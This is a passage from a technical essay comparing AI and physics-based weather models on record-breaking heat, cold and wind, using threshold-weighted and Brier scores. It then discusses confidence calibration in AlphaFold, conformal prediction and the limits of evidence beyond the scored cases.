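Here φ(a) is the height of the standard normal curve at a, and 1 − Φ(a) is the chance of a value above a. For a threshold of 40 °C, a is 1 and the shortfall is 2 × 0.2420/0.1587 = 3.05.

The forecast was the same in both cases, and it was the best possible forecast of the average. Its apparent shortfall grew only because a higher threshold discards more of the cooler days. The shortfall grows almost linearly, reaching 6.57 degrees for days above 44 °C. Van Velthoven and colleagues prove that, in general, raising the threshold can never shrink the expected shortfall of a perfect forecast of the average, whatever the distribution. An underestimate that grows with the margin is therefore not, by itself, evidence of a cap. They add that real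 data combine many places and weather situations, so the proof does not predict the exact curve that Zhang and colleagues found.

The example explains why the AI models looked too low, but not why HRES looked better. Wessel and colleagues point out that HRES is a single possible course of the weather, and argue that comparing it with an average is not like for like. But if HRES were just one random draw from the same distribution, its forecasts would also average 38 °C on the days that turned out hotter than 40 °C, so it would have the same shortfall of 3.05 degrees. Its RMSE on those days would be worse, at 3.8 degrees compared with 3.2 for the average, because single draws scatter. A single run can beat a perfect average on records only if it has better information, leans towards extremes or is scored against a reference that favours it.

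In the data of Wessel and colleagues, HRES was warmer than the IFS ensemble average in more than 80% of heat-record cases, whereas a random draw from the ensemble would be warmer about half the time. One likely reason is that HRES ran on a finer grid than the ensemble in 2022. HRES-fc0, the reference in that comparison, has the same fine grid, so HRES could match local hot spots that the ensemble smoothed out.

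### The forecaster's dilemma

Scoring only the days that turned out extreme also rewards exaggeration. If a forecaster in the example always said 41 °C, the RMSE would be 0.9 degrees on days above 40 °C but 3.6 degrees over all days, compared with 2 degrees over all days for a forecaster who always said 38 °C. The exaggerated forecast scores better on the hot days because that score leaves out its false alarms. A forecaster who knows that only extreme outcomes will count therefore has a reason to predict extremes more often than they happen, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma.

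Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and write that researchers should never use error on records as the only criterion. They argue that the models' similar errors over all cases, along with the precision and recall results, suggest that exaggeration did not decide the comparison.

For probabilistic forecasts, the threshold-weighted CRPS avoids the dilemma. Researchers fix a threshold in advance, such as the old record, replace every ensemble member and outcome below it with the threshold value, and then calculate the ordinary CRPS. Differences among temperatures below the threshold no longer affect the score, but every case stays in the average, including those in which the forecast gave some chance of a record and none occurred.

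Take a threshold of 40 °C and three ensembles with two members each.

| Members | Score if it reaches 43 °C | Score if it reaches 37 °C | Average if 10% of such days reach 43 °C | Average if 50% do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 and 39 | 3.0 | 0 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| 38 and 42 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 42 and 44 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 1.5 |

Lower scores are better. The third ensemble scores best on record days alone, but its false alarms raise its score on other days. The cautious first ensemble has the best average when records are unlikely, and the ensemble with one member on each side of the threshold has the best average when records happen half the time.

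The simpler Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability of a record and the outcome, which is 1 if the record was broken and 0 if it was not. Both are proper scores, so exaggerating a forecast does not improve either score on average.

### Heat records in 2022

Wessel and colleagues used these scores to compare the IFS ensemble with two operational AI ensembles, GenCast and WeatherNext 2 (the operational version of FGN). They tested forecasts of heat on land in 2022, up to five days ahead, and scored all the models against HRES-fc0. They again took the old records from ERA5 for 1979 to 2017. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records was 24% better than the IFS ensemble's, and GenCast's was 21% better. The threshold-weighted CRPS gave similar results, and the AI models were ahead in every region.

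Depending on the lead time, 39% to 45% of the heat records were hotter than every member of the IFS ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11% to 21% for GenCast. During the July 2022 heatwave, the IFS ensemble for London converged on temperatures that were too low, and every member was too cool even twelve hours ahead. The AI ensembles, particularly GenCast's, still assigned substantial probability to temperatures near the observed one.

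The share of records that an ensemble misses counts only records that happened, so an ensemble can improve it by forecasting too many records. Wessel and colleagues also tested the IFS ensemble with a standard statistical correction fitted to its forecasts from 2018 and 2019. The corrected ensemble missed 9% to 16% of the records, about the same as WeatherNext 2, but it also forecast too many, and its Brier score was only 14% better than the uncorrected ensemble's. That still closed more than half of the gap to WeatherNext 2, so much of the IFS ensemble's disadvantage came from errors that a correction fitted to past forecasts could remove.

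A forecast is calibrated if events to which it gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. A model can be calibrated for ordinary temperatures and still be wrong about extremes, so Wessel and colleagues separately added up the probabilities that each model gave to records and compared the sum with the number of records broken. The sum was within about 6% of that number for both AI models. For the IFS ensemble, it was about a third too low before the correction and almost 40% too high after it. When a record was broken, the AI ensembles also gave a reliable range for how far the temperature would pass the old record. These sums cover the whole year and all regions, so overestimates in some seasons or regions could cancel underestimates in others.

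Neither AI model had trained directly on station readings, so the comparison with 5,778 weather stations is an important check. WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for records by 10% to 19% over the IFS ensemble, and GenCast by 7% to 16%. But 50% to 52% of station records were hotter than every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62% to 63% for the IFS ensemble. The ranking is the same as in the earlier comparison, but the gaps are smaller and the AI models missed far more records than they did there. This is probably partly because a forecast for a whole grid cell smooths out the local conditions that a thermometer measures.

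### Further beyond the old record

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested whether the advantage lasts as records become more extreme, and included cold and wind. They compared the IFS ensemble for 2022 with four AI ensembles: ArchesWeatherGen, WeatherNext 2, the small version of GenCast, and U-Cast, a deliberately simple model. Their grid was much coarser, with points 1.5 degrees apart, or about 170 kilometres at the equator.

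To make records comparable between places, they measured the margin in units of local variability. If a town's July record is 38 °C and its hottest July temperature has a year-to-year standard deviation of 1.5 °C, a value two standard deviations above the record is 41 °C. The table shows how much better or worse the AI models' threshold-weighted CRPS was than the IFS ensemble's for two-day forecasts scored against ERA5.

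| | Cases beyond the old record | AI models' score | Cases two standard deviations further | AI models' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 5,129 | 18% to 34% better | 28 | 55% to 62% better |
| Cold | 1,665 | 34% to 41% better | 203 | 20% to 42% better |
| Wind | 2,971 | 16% to 19% better for three models, 29% worse for small GenCast | 200 | Better for the same three models, 37% worse for small GenCast |

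The advantages shrank at longer lead times. At ten days, the improvement at the old record was only 2% to 10% for heat and 9% to 17% for cold. For wind records two standard deviations beyond the old limit, WeatherNext 2 and U-Cast fell slightly behind the IFS ensemble, and only ArchesWeatherGen stayed ahead.

The large improvement for the most extreme heat is weaker evidence than it looks. Only 28 cases were that extreme, and most of the gain came from cases in which no such heat occurred. The IFS ensemble's probabilities of such heat added up to more than eight times the number of cases in which it occurred, so false alarms made its score much worse. On the 28 extreme cases, WeatherNext 2's ordinary CRPS was 18% worse than the IFS ensemble's, although its threshold-weighted score over all cases was 61% better.

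Even at the old record, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's gain for heat came from cases in which no record was set. For the other three models the share was between 54% and 58%, so they also did better when records were broken. Avoiding false alarms is useful, since people stop heeding warnings that rarely come true. But the part of the score from cases in which a record was broken measures how well a model forecasts the heat that does arrive.

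The cold results are more convincing on this point. In the 203 most extreme cases, all four AI models did better on the events themselves. WeatherNext 2's threshold-weighted CRPS averaged 0.38 degrees on these cases, about half the IFS ensemble's 0.74.

### When the reference decides the ranking

ERA5 and HRES-fc0 often differ on whether a record was broken. In 2022, Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records in ERA5 and 795,818 in HRES-fc0, but only 317,268 were in both. Many of the rest were close to a record in the other reference. The differences were large in mountains and along coasts, where HRES-fc0's finer grid captures more detail.

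To see how much this matters, Van Velthoven and colleagues went back to the deterministic forecasts for 2020. They used ERA5 to select the records, then measured every model's errors against each reference. The table gives the RMSE of forecasts two days ahead, in degrees for heat and cold and in metres per second for wind.

| Model | Heat, ERA5 | Heat, HRES-fc0 | Cold, ERA5 | Cold, HRES-fc0 | Wind, ERA5 | Wind, HRES-fc0 |
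|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 1.35 | 1.16 |
| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 | 2.00 | 1.69 | 1.59 | 1.51 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 | 2.26 | 1.70 | 1.60 | 1.53 |
| Fuxi | 1.42 | 1.49 | 1.91 | 1.69 | 1.50 | 1.43 |

For heat and cold, all three AI models have smaller errors than HRES when scored against ERA5, but larger errors when the same forecasts for the same cases are scored against HRES-fc0. The main test by Zhang and colleagues scores each model against its own reference. This gives a heat error of 0.87 degrees for HRES and 1.42 for GraphCast, which makes HRES appear much more accurate.

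Scoring HRES against HRES-fc0 and the AI models against ERA5 also tends to favour HRES on heat records, because a case is more likely to count as a record in ERA5 if ERA5 overestimates the temperature there. HRES-fc0 need not contain the same error, so its values for these cases tend to be less extreme and easier to forecast. The AI models had to match the ERA5 values that had qualified as records. HRES's error on the heat records is even slightly lower than its 0.96-degree error over all cases.

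Selecting cases by the forecasts did not remove the reversal either. In the 1,716 cases where both GraphCast and HRES forecast a heat record, GraphCast had the smaller error against ERA5, and HRES had the smaller error against HRES-fc0. Zhang and colleagues ran a version of this check with operational GraphCast and scored it against HRES-fc0, so their result agrees with the HRES-fc0 half of this finding.

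The probabilistic comparisons also depend on the reference. When Wessel and colleagues scored the forecasts against ERA5 instead of HRES-fc0, the operational AI models lost most of their advantage for heat records. Their Brier scores were better than the IFS ensemble's at times when most of the world's land is in daylight, but worse when most of it is dark. Much of the loss came from records that appear only in HRES-fc0. The models had given these a high probability, which counted as a success against HRES-fc0 but as a false alarm against ERA5. A version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 clearly beat the IFS ensemble when scored against ERA5, but did worst of all when scored against HRES-fc0.

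AI models learn the errors in the data they train on, so they look better when scored against a reference with the same errors. Wessel and colleagues consider HRES-fc0 the more reliable reference because it has a finer grid and comes from a newer version of the model. The station results support them on the ranking for heat. But both references also use station readings, so this check is not fully independent.

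### Misses, false alarms and a partial reply

The closest thing to a reply is *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), co-written by Zhongwei Zhang, who was also first author on the *Science Advances* paper. The 2026 paper compared HRES with the operational versions of GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Microsoft's Aurora, using forecasts from 2022 and scoring all four models against the same operational analysis.

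HRES tended to come first in scores that covered only the records that happened, while the AI models generally came first in weighted scores over all cases. The rankings differ because the models make different kinds of mistake. The AI models forecast too few extremes, so most of their errors on extremes are misses. HRES forecasts extremes more often, so most of its errors are false alarms, which a score limited to actual records doesn't count.

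A weighted score can have its own bias. Biegert and colleagues used a version of squared error for values beyond a threshold. It penalises some false alarms three times as heavily as the matching misses. With a threshold of 40 °C, a forecast of 39 for a day that reaches 41 scores 1, while a forecast of 41 for a day that reaches 39 scores 3. The best forecast under this score is still the average outcome, which is what the AI models learn to give.

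Biegert and colleagues therefore also split the scores into two parts. Discrimination measures how well a model's forecasts separate situations that lead to extremes from those that do not, and miscalibration measures how far the forecast values are from what they should be in those situations. Most of the difference between the models came from miscalibration. This matters for the argument about extrapolation because a statistical correction can often repair miscalibration but cannot add information that a forecast lacks. The finding that deterministic AI models forecast too few records still holds, but it is weaker evidence that they cannot identify the conditions that lead to a record.

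The most recent review, by Messori and colleagues, still favours physics-based models for record-breaking weather. They searched the literature on 30 October 2026 and included only peer-reviewed papers, so they left out the preprints that appeared that month. Only a handful of the 73 papers they reviewed address records explicitly, and almost all of those use deterministic models. The most comprehensive is the study by Zhang and colleagues. The review therefore adds little independent evidence about probabilistic models. Messori and colleagues mention conflicting results in work not yet peer-reviewed, and write that further gains by AI models would not surprise them.

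Case studies of single events give mixed evidence. In the Pacific Northwest heatwave of 2021, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather were about as accurate as HRES locally but less accurate over the whole region and period, although HRES did worse on the sharp drop in temperature after the peak. In a heatwave in northern China in June 2023, the AI ensemble GenEPS gave better probabilities than ECMWF's ensemble, but the averages of both were too cool in the north-east.

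### How far the evidence goes for each kind of record

The best probabilistic AI models forecast heat better than the IFS ensemble in 2022. This holds when forecasts are scored against station observations or HRES-fc0, and models trained on ERA5 also do better when scored against ERA5. The main weakness is that both studies cover the same year, so a few large heatwaves may have shaped the results. Deterministic AI models, however, underestimate temperatures during record heat and forecast it too rarely. Anyone who issues warnings from a single AI forecast should allow for this bias, whatever its cause.

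The evidence for cold is similar but comes mainly from Van Velthoven and colleagues, since Wessel and colleagues tested only heat. The gains on the coldest events are encouraging, but only ArchesWeatherGen and WeatherNext 2 beat HRES-fc0 throughout, and nobody has yet confirmed the result at weather stations. When a cold front crossed the US High Plains in December 2022, temperatures fell by more than 34 °C in twelve hours. According to Messori and colleagues, AI models predicted the front's timing and location better than physics-based models three to four days ahead, but did not reproduce the extreme temperature contrast across it.

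The case for physics-based models is stronger for wind. In the 2020 forecasts, HRES had the smallest errors on observed wind records against both references, regardless of which was used to select the records. But when Van Velthoven and colleagues scored forecasts for 2022 against ERA5, three of the four AI ensembles beat the IFS ensemble for winds at the old record. That advantage faded for stronger winds and longer lead times, and when HRES-fc0 was the reference, only WeatherNext 2 was clearly ahead. The coarse grid also averages out the local peaks and gusts that do the most damage, so a good score on it may not mean a good forecast of a destructive wind.

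No comparable test exists for record rain. Zhang and colleagues left rain out for the same reason as GraphCast's developers, and the October studies did not include it either. Apart from the Dubai storm, the best-known case is the July 2021 rain in Henan, China, which broke the national record for rainfall in a single hour. GraphCast forecast the location of the rain better than HRES did and, from a few days ahead, its timing too, but it forecast less total rain than HRES and less than fell. A few such cases cannot show which kind of model is better.

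### Why a broken record may not test extrapolation

Zhang and colleagues treated a broken local record as a case outside the training range, but the training data may contain similar days from other places or months. A temperature that would break a town's March record may be ordinary there in July, or in March a few hundred kilometres to the south. A model can forecast such a day correctly by applying what it learned from other places (translocation) or from warmer months in the same place.

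Some of the 2022 records may not have been new for that place and time of year. Wessel and colleagues took their limits from 1979 to 2017, but WeatherNext 2 was trained on data up to 2021, so a value counted as a heat record in 2022 could have been exceeded in 2019. Van Velthoven and colleagues reduced this problem by extending the baseline to 2021. Their records were also locally new to the small GenCast, whose training data ended earlier, and it still beat the IFS ensemble on heat and cold records when scored against ERA5. This is good evidence that a local record is not a hard limit for an AI model, although the model may have learned from similar extremes at other places in its training data.

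A model can also score better than a rival without being able to forecast records. Suppose 10 records fall in 10,000 cases. The physics-based model gives a 50% chance of a record to each of those 10 cases and to 90 cases without one, and zero to the rest. Its Brier scores add up to 100 × 0.25 = 25. A model that gives every case a probability of zero scores 1 on each of the 10 records and 0 on everything else, for a total of 10, which is better because lower Brier scores are better.

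The real AI ensembles, by contrast, can produce values well beyond the local record. Even for the most extreme heat, the probabilities from ArchesWeatherGen and WeatherNext 2 added up to about two-thirds of the number of cases that occurred, and those from the other two models added up to more than twice that number. But part of the AI models' advantage over the IFS ensemble comes from the IFS ensemble's excess of false alarms, and a growing advantage does not mean that the AI models become more accurate as the heat becomes more extreme.

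Wessel and colleagues likewise write that their results do not rule out limits on extrapolation. They recommend removing extreme events from the training data and retraining the models, as researchers have done for cyclones. For heat, that would mean removing the hottest days at the test locations and similar heatwaves elsewhere, then scoring the retrained ensemble on both the events that occurred and the false alarms.

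## Whether a model's own confidence can replace a score

Retraining a large model without its most extreme examples is expensive, and many unfamiliar cases have no measurements to score it against. A cheaper proposal is to use the model on these cases anyway, as long as it also estimates how likely it is to be wrong. People would act on the confident outputs and check or ignore the rest.

The proposal works only if the confidence estimates are calibrated, as the AI ensembles' probabilities roughly were for the heat records of 2022. pLDDT is calibrated if residues with a value of 80 have a true lDDT of about 80 on average. Researchers can check this only where they know the right answers, so calibration is itself a score, and it applies to the cases on which they measured it. *From Hallucination to Reliability* (2025) argues that AlphaFold 3's confidence estimates help users only if they track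 accuracy, and that DeepMind therefore had to test them on independent data.

DeepMind trained pLDDT, AlphaFold's confidence score, to match accuracy on solved structures. The claim that pLDDT is still reliable for proteins unlike those is separate from the claim that the predicted structures are right, and it could hold even where the structures are wrong. A system that fails on new cases but gives them low confidence does little harm. But AlphaFold gives some disordered regions confident structures, and FourCastNet, when trained without strong cyclones, forecast a weak Hurricane Lee with no sign that anything was wrong.

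### How often confident predictions are wrong

Large errors also occur in confident predictions of ordinary, well-ordered proteins. In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) compared AlphaFold 2's predictions with recent crystal structures. X-ray crystallography produces a density map that shows where the atoms are, and researchers fit a structure to the map. For 102 proteins, the team calculated the maps without using the published structures, so the maps were not biased towards those structures. To find out how much disagreement is normal, they also compared 926 pairs of structures in which the same molecule had formed two different kinds of crystal.

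| pLDDT | Median error in backbone position | Share of residues more than 2 ångströms off |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 ångströms | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 ångströms | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 ångströms | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 ångströms | 77% |
| Two crystals of the same molecule | 0.3 ångströms | 5% |

pLDDT clearly separates better predictions from worse ones. But even above 90, one residue in ten was more than 2 ångströms off, twice the rate between repeated crystals.

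The side chains, which line the pockets where drugs bind, also had errors. Among residues with a pLDDT of at least 70, 20% of side chains differed substantially from the published structure, and 7% clearly did not fit the density map. Between repeated crystals, the corresponding figures were 6% and 2%. Side chains of residues that the original publications discussed, often because of their function, failed to fit the map just as often (53 of 733).

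pLDDT estimates only whether a residue is at the right distance from its neighbours, so some of the backbone errors do not count against it. In the moderately to highly confident parts of the predictions, distances between nearby atoms were typically off by 0.1 ångströms, the same as the difference between repeated crystals. Distances of about 50 ångströms were typically off by 0.7, compared with 0.4 between crystals. A residue can therefore be the right distance from its neighbours and still be in the wrong place because the whole chain is slightly bent. Terwilliger and colleagues accept DeepMind's finding that pLDDT is unbiased on average, but the 10% figure shows that a value above 90 does not guarantee that a residue is in the right place.

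These error rates may not apply to other proteins. All the proteins in the sample had crystallised, and 86% of their residues had a pLDDT above 90, compared with 36% of residues in human proteins. The figures for the lower bands come from relatively few residues.

### AlphaFold 3's confidence on unfamiliar cases

A confidence estimate can rank predictions well and still give the wrong probabilities. Recent studies suggest that the ranking carries over to new cases better than the probabilities do.

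*Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* includes a test of AlphaFold 3 on 100 proteins and complexes without close relatives in its training data. The correlation between AlphaFold 3's confidence and its accuracy was 0.59 for single chains and 0.72 for complexes. Confidence was much less useful for choosing among five predictions of the same protein. The top-ranked prediction was the most accurate only about 25% of the time, compared with 20% for a random choice. When it wasn't the most accurate, it was usually close because the five predictions were similar, but in a few cases it scored more than 0.4 lower than the best one on DockQ, a 0-to-1 scale for contacts between proteins.

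Confidence was also higher when the archive held a similar structure before the training cutoff. A good confidence estimate would show the same pattern if predictions are less accurate for unfamiliar structures, so this is not clear evidence for the paper's view that confidence reflects familiarity more than quality. A better reason for concern is that average confidence was still 0.62, above the usual cut-off of 0.6, after the researchers had replaced 20% of each protein's residues with ones chosen to disrupt it. But this test, like the one with altered binding sites, gives no error rate because the true structures are unknown.

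For drug-like molecules, Škrinjar and colleagues tested whether a confidence threshold could separate correct poses from incorrect ones, using equal numbers of both at every level of similarity to the training data. The threshold correctly classified 70% to 90% of Boltz-1's poses and less than 75% of those from AlphaFold 3, Chai-1 and Protenix. Its accuracy showed no clear decline for unfamiliar complexes. *Can AI-Predicted Complexes Teach Machine Learning to Compute Drug Binding Affinity?* likewise found that Boltz-1x's confidence estimates lost less accuracy on unfamiliar complexes than its poses did.

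This is encouraging, but the same confidence value can still mean different things for familiar and unfamiliar complexes. Suppose that 75% of right poses pass the threshold and 75% of wrong ones fail it, whatever the complex. If 80% of all poses are right, as they might be for familiar complexes, the share of passing poses that are right is

0.75 × 0.8 / (0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2) = 92%

If only 30% of all poses are right, the same calculation gives 56%. A chemist who had learned from familiar complexes to trust confident poses would be wrong almost half the time on unfamiliar complexes.

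AlphaFold's ipTM score expresses its confidence in how the chains of a complex fit together. Biologists often read an ipTM of 0.8 as an 80% chance of success, although DeepMind never designed it as a probability. In *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality*, Sagadinov, Viliuga and Elofsson (2026) compared ipTM with the actual rate of high-quality predictions on 1,922 complexes and found an average gap of 44 percentage points. They then fitted a curve that converts ipTM into a probability, which reduced the gap to about 1 point on complexes left out of the fitting.

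The curve did much worse on 304 complexes from another collection. For medium-quality predictions, the average gap rose from about 1 point to 16, worse than the 9 points for unconverted ipTM. For high-quality predictions, it was 8 points, still much better than the 31 points for unconverted ipTM. The ranking was only slightly less accurate than before. A new curve fitted to about 30 complexes from the second collection did better than unconverted ipTM at every quality level, but fitting it required new scores from complexes with known structures.

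### A range with a guarantee

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, adds a range to each prediction and guarantees how often the range will contain the right answer. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe a simple version:

1. Train the model on part of the data.
2. Run it on n other cases with known answers, called the calibration set, and record the size of each error.
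3. Choose an acceptable share of misses, α. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. Call it q.
4. For each new case, report the range from q below the prediction to q above it.

With 99 calibration cases and α = 10%, q is the 90th smallest error. If that error is 1.8 degrees and the forecast is 30 °C, the range is 28.2 to 31.8 °C. The new case brings the number of errors to 100, and its error is equally likely to have any rank among them, so it has a 90% chance of being one of the 90 smallest. This is true even for a bad model, but its ranges will be wide. With fewer than nine calibration cases, the required position is beyond the end of the list, so the range is infinite.

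The argument assumes exchangeability, which means every ordering of the 100 cases is equally likely. That is true if all the cases are drawn at random from the same population, but not if the new case is of a different kind.

*Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty* (Srivastava and Kassetty, 2026) tests a model's confidence ranges on molecules unlike those used to calibrate them. The model was trained on 2,499 molecules to predict how readily a molecule dissolves in fat, then tested on molecules with new scaffolds (the ring systems at a molecule's core). When the calibration molecules had the same scaffolds as the training data, ranges meant to contain 90% of the answers contained 84.1%. When the same model was instead calibrated on 428 laboratory-measured molecules that also had new scaffolds, its ranges contained 90.4% of the answers for the same test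 molecules.

Coverage, the share of answers inside their ranges, does not always fall. On a second dataset, about which molecules pass from the blood into the brain, it stayed above 90% with either calibration set, although calibrating on familiar scaffolds did not guarantee this.

### What average coverage can hide

Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies to the average over all cases. Suppose 95% of cases are familiar and 5% are new. If the ranges contain the right answer for 94.7% of the familiar cases and none of the new ones, they contain it for 0.95 × 94.7%, or about 90%, of all cases. Barber and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients overall but could be wrong for every patient under 25.

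Real datasets contain milder versions of this problem. *Null-Corrected Conditional Coverage in Materials Property Prediction* (Boruah, 2026) reports predictions of the band gap, which affects how well a material conducts electricity, for 4,604 materials. Overall coverage was 90.2%, but coverage was 99.3% in the quarter with the lowest predicted values and 77.7% in the quarter with the highest. Calibrating each quarter separately brought all four close to 90%. When the materials were divided into eighths, some groups again fell short of 90%.

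Small samples make such gaps hard to find. With only 88 test cases, the worst of four groups would appear to fall 6 to 10 points short by chance, even if the true coverage were the same in all four.

Rare classes are especially easy to miss. *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening* (2026) used the same brain-penetration data and found that ordinary conformal prediction covered only 64.8% of the rarer class, and 61.3% when the test molecules had new scaffolds. Calibrating each class separately raised coverage of the rarer class on new scaffolds to 94.1%, but this works only if the calibration set contains enough examples of that class.

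A guarantee of coverage for every individual case would be better, but Barber and colleagues explain that earlier work has shown this to be impossible without assumptions about the population. If inputs vary continuously, any method with such a guarantee must give ranges of infinite average length for almost every input. This is because the data almost never contain the exact input in question, and without an assumption of smoothness, the right answer there could differ sharply from the answers at nearby inputs.

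Barber and colleagues also studied a weaker guarantee, for every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. A crude way to achieve it is to use ranges that miss only 0.5% of all cases, because even if every miss falls in one such group, at most 5% of that group is affected. But ranges that miss so rarely are usually very wide, and the team proved that no method can do essentially better. Narrower ranges are possible if the guarantee covers only a limited set of groups, such as patients similar to the one being treated.

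### Correcting for a known shift

If new cases differ from the calibration set in a known way, conformal prediction can use the same density ratio w(x) as importance weighting. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give each calibration error a weight proportional to w(x) and find q from the weighted list. The new case also gets a share of the weight:

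share = w(x) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x))

Its error is unknown, so the method treats it as infinite. If its share is greater than α, the range is infinite too.

In the earlier example of 1,000 scored days, one of them hot, the hot day had a weight of 500 and all the days together had 1,000. A new hot day adds another 500, so its share of the total is 500/1,500, or a third. For 90% coverage, the range is infinite. This is sensible because the error on one hot day is too little evidence to set a limit. By a standard formula, the 1,000 weighted days contain about as much information as four unweighted ones.

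Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections. Unweighted ranges contained 90.2% of the answers for similar test cases, but 82.2% after the researchers deliberately changed the mix of test cases. Coverage rose to 90.8% with the correct weights and 91.0% with weights estimated from the inputs alone.

The correction needs the same two conditions as importance weighting, and estimated weights can hide the fact that some kinds of new case could never appear in the calibration set. In the wing experiment, one estimation method sometimes assigned a probability of 1 to an input coming from the new group, which made its weight infinite. The researchers capped the probabilities to avoid numerical problems. That is reasonable in a test where the groups are known to overlap, but elsewhere a cap could produce a finite range for a kind of case that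 the calibration set could never contain.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Another approach looks for inputs unlike the training data. The simplest detectors measure the distance from a new input to the nearest training example. They need no right answers and catch cases that differ in the measured features, but the choice of features determines which cases they miss. Škrinjar and colleagues found that the usual limits, 40% similarity in protein sequence and 85% in a ligand's chemical structure, classed many complexes as new even though they closely matched older ones. Their measure tracks accuracy better, but it requires the true pose, so nobody can calculate it before solving the structure.

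Distance from the training data is also an imperfect guide to error. *Evaluating deep learning based structure prediction methods on antibody–antigen complexes* reports that AlphaFold 3 did worse on complexes without similar structures in its training data. But the model succeeded on some dissimilar complexes and failed on some similar ones. To judge a distance measure, researchers have to check whether errors increase with distance on cases with known answers. In Srivastava and Kassetty's data on fat solubility, the correlation between a molecule's novelty and the model's error was only 0.22.

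Chemists often set a rule for how far from its training data a model can be trusted. A model's applicability domain is the set of molecules for which its developers consider its predictions reliable. They may define it by limits on properties such as size, or by a minimum similarity to the training molecules. A fixed domain prevents obvious misuse, such as applying a model of small drug-like molecules to a long polymer. Predictions inside the domain can still be wrong, because some very similar molecules have very different properties (these pairs are called activity cliffs), and because a molecule can be within every limit and still combine its features in a new way. To test a domain, chemists can measure molecules on both sides of the boundary and compare the model's errors. Measuring only those inside shows how reliable the model is there, but not whether the boundary is in the right place.

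If several networks fit the same data but give different answers for a new case, the data probably do not settle the answer. In Srivastava and Kassetty's brain-penetration data, the 10% of molecules on which three models disagreed most had almost five times the average error rate. But disagreement correlated much more strongly with how much the measured results varied among similar training molecules (0.53) than with novelty (0.16), so it mostly identified conflicting data rather than missing data. Srivastava and Kassetty note that their small ensemble of decision-tree models is weak at detecting novelty, and that neural networks might do better.

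Models trained on the same data can make the same error. All five of the FourCastNet networks trained without strong cyclones made the same mistake about Hurricane Lee, so comparing them would have given no warning. Repeated runs of AlphaFold 3 can also agree on a wrong answer. *Stable simulations do not guarantee functional engagement* reports five AlphaFold 3 predictions of how the drug seladelpar binds to the receptor PPARγ. Four agreed on roughly the same pose, about 8 ångströms from the real one. The fifth was only 3.5 ångströms off, but AlphaFold 3 gave it the lowest confidence.

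Comparing models that work in different ways should reveal more errors. *Adversarial Sequence Mutations* recommends checking AlphaFold 3 against ESMFold, which uses no alignment and changes its prediction sooner as residues are replaced. But ESMFold is less accurate overall, so many disagreements would be its own mistakes. Researchers can test how useful the check is by counting how often both models agree on a wrong answer, but only for proteins with known structures.

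### What a confidence signal can support

The most direct use of a confidence signal is to abstain, or give no answer, when confidence is low. This makes sense when a wrong answer does more harm than a missing one. A biologist who uses only residues with a pLDDT above 90 avoids many errors but gives up almost two-thirds of the residues in human proteins.

Abstention can also make decisions worse. Srivastava and Kassetty simulated a search for the most fat-soluble molecules, with enough money to test 15% of the candidates. When they chose the molecules with the highest predicted values, 61.5% were hits. When they first discarded the fifth of the molecules whose predictions had the widest ranges, the hit rate fell to 59.1%. Discarding the most novel fifth instead made no detectable difference. Abstention therefore has to be tested on the decision itself to see whether it helps.

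When a model has low confidence in a case, the case can go to another method, such as a physics-based forecast or an experiment. Another model helps only if it does better on those cases, and its average score may not show whether it does. An experiment avoids this problem because the new data can expose a wrong prediction. According to *AlphaFold two years on*, Terwilliger and colleagues used AlphaFold's predictions as starting models for 215 crystal structures where this approach had probably failed before, and it worked for 208. The predictions only had to be close enough for the researchers to correct the remaining errors using the X-ray data.

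Confidence can also guide what to measure next, since researchers are likely to learn the most from low-confidence and unfamiliar cases. But choosing cases this way breaks exchangeability, because the model's earlier results determine which cases come next. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) describes weighted methods that can restore the guarantee if researchers account for how they chose the cases.

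Laboratories should also test some confident predictions, chosen at random from the unfamiliar cases that matter to users. If they test only the doubtful ones, they may never discover that the model is confidently wrong about a whole class of proteins or molecules. If the cases are independent, thirty such tests without a failure would suggest that confident predictions of that kind are wrong less than about 10% of the time.

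## The argument that use beyond the scored cases needs unverified claims

Thirty random tests can limit how wrong a model is likely to be on one kind of case, but people usually want to use it on other kinds too. A general argument holds that a safety case for such a use must then include at least one claim that scoring has not verified:

1. Scores are evidence about cases like those scored.
2. The region of use contains cases that differ from the scored ones in ways that may matter.
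3. The scores alone cannot show whether the differences matter.
4. A safety case for that use therefore contains at least one claim that scoring has not verified.

The last step follows because a safety case has to cover the full range of use, including unfamiliar cases. If the scores do not establish what happens in those cases, the safety case needs other support.

"Unverified" here means only that nobody has compared enough outputs with measurements to check the claim. The claim may still be true, and there may be good evidence for it. The argument does not show that the use is unsafe.

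### If the system has learned the underlying laws

Someone could reject the first premise by pointing to physical laws, which hold far beyond the experiments that test them. If AlphaFold has learned how proteins fold, or GraphCast how air moves, their scores are evidence about every protein or every storm.

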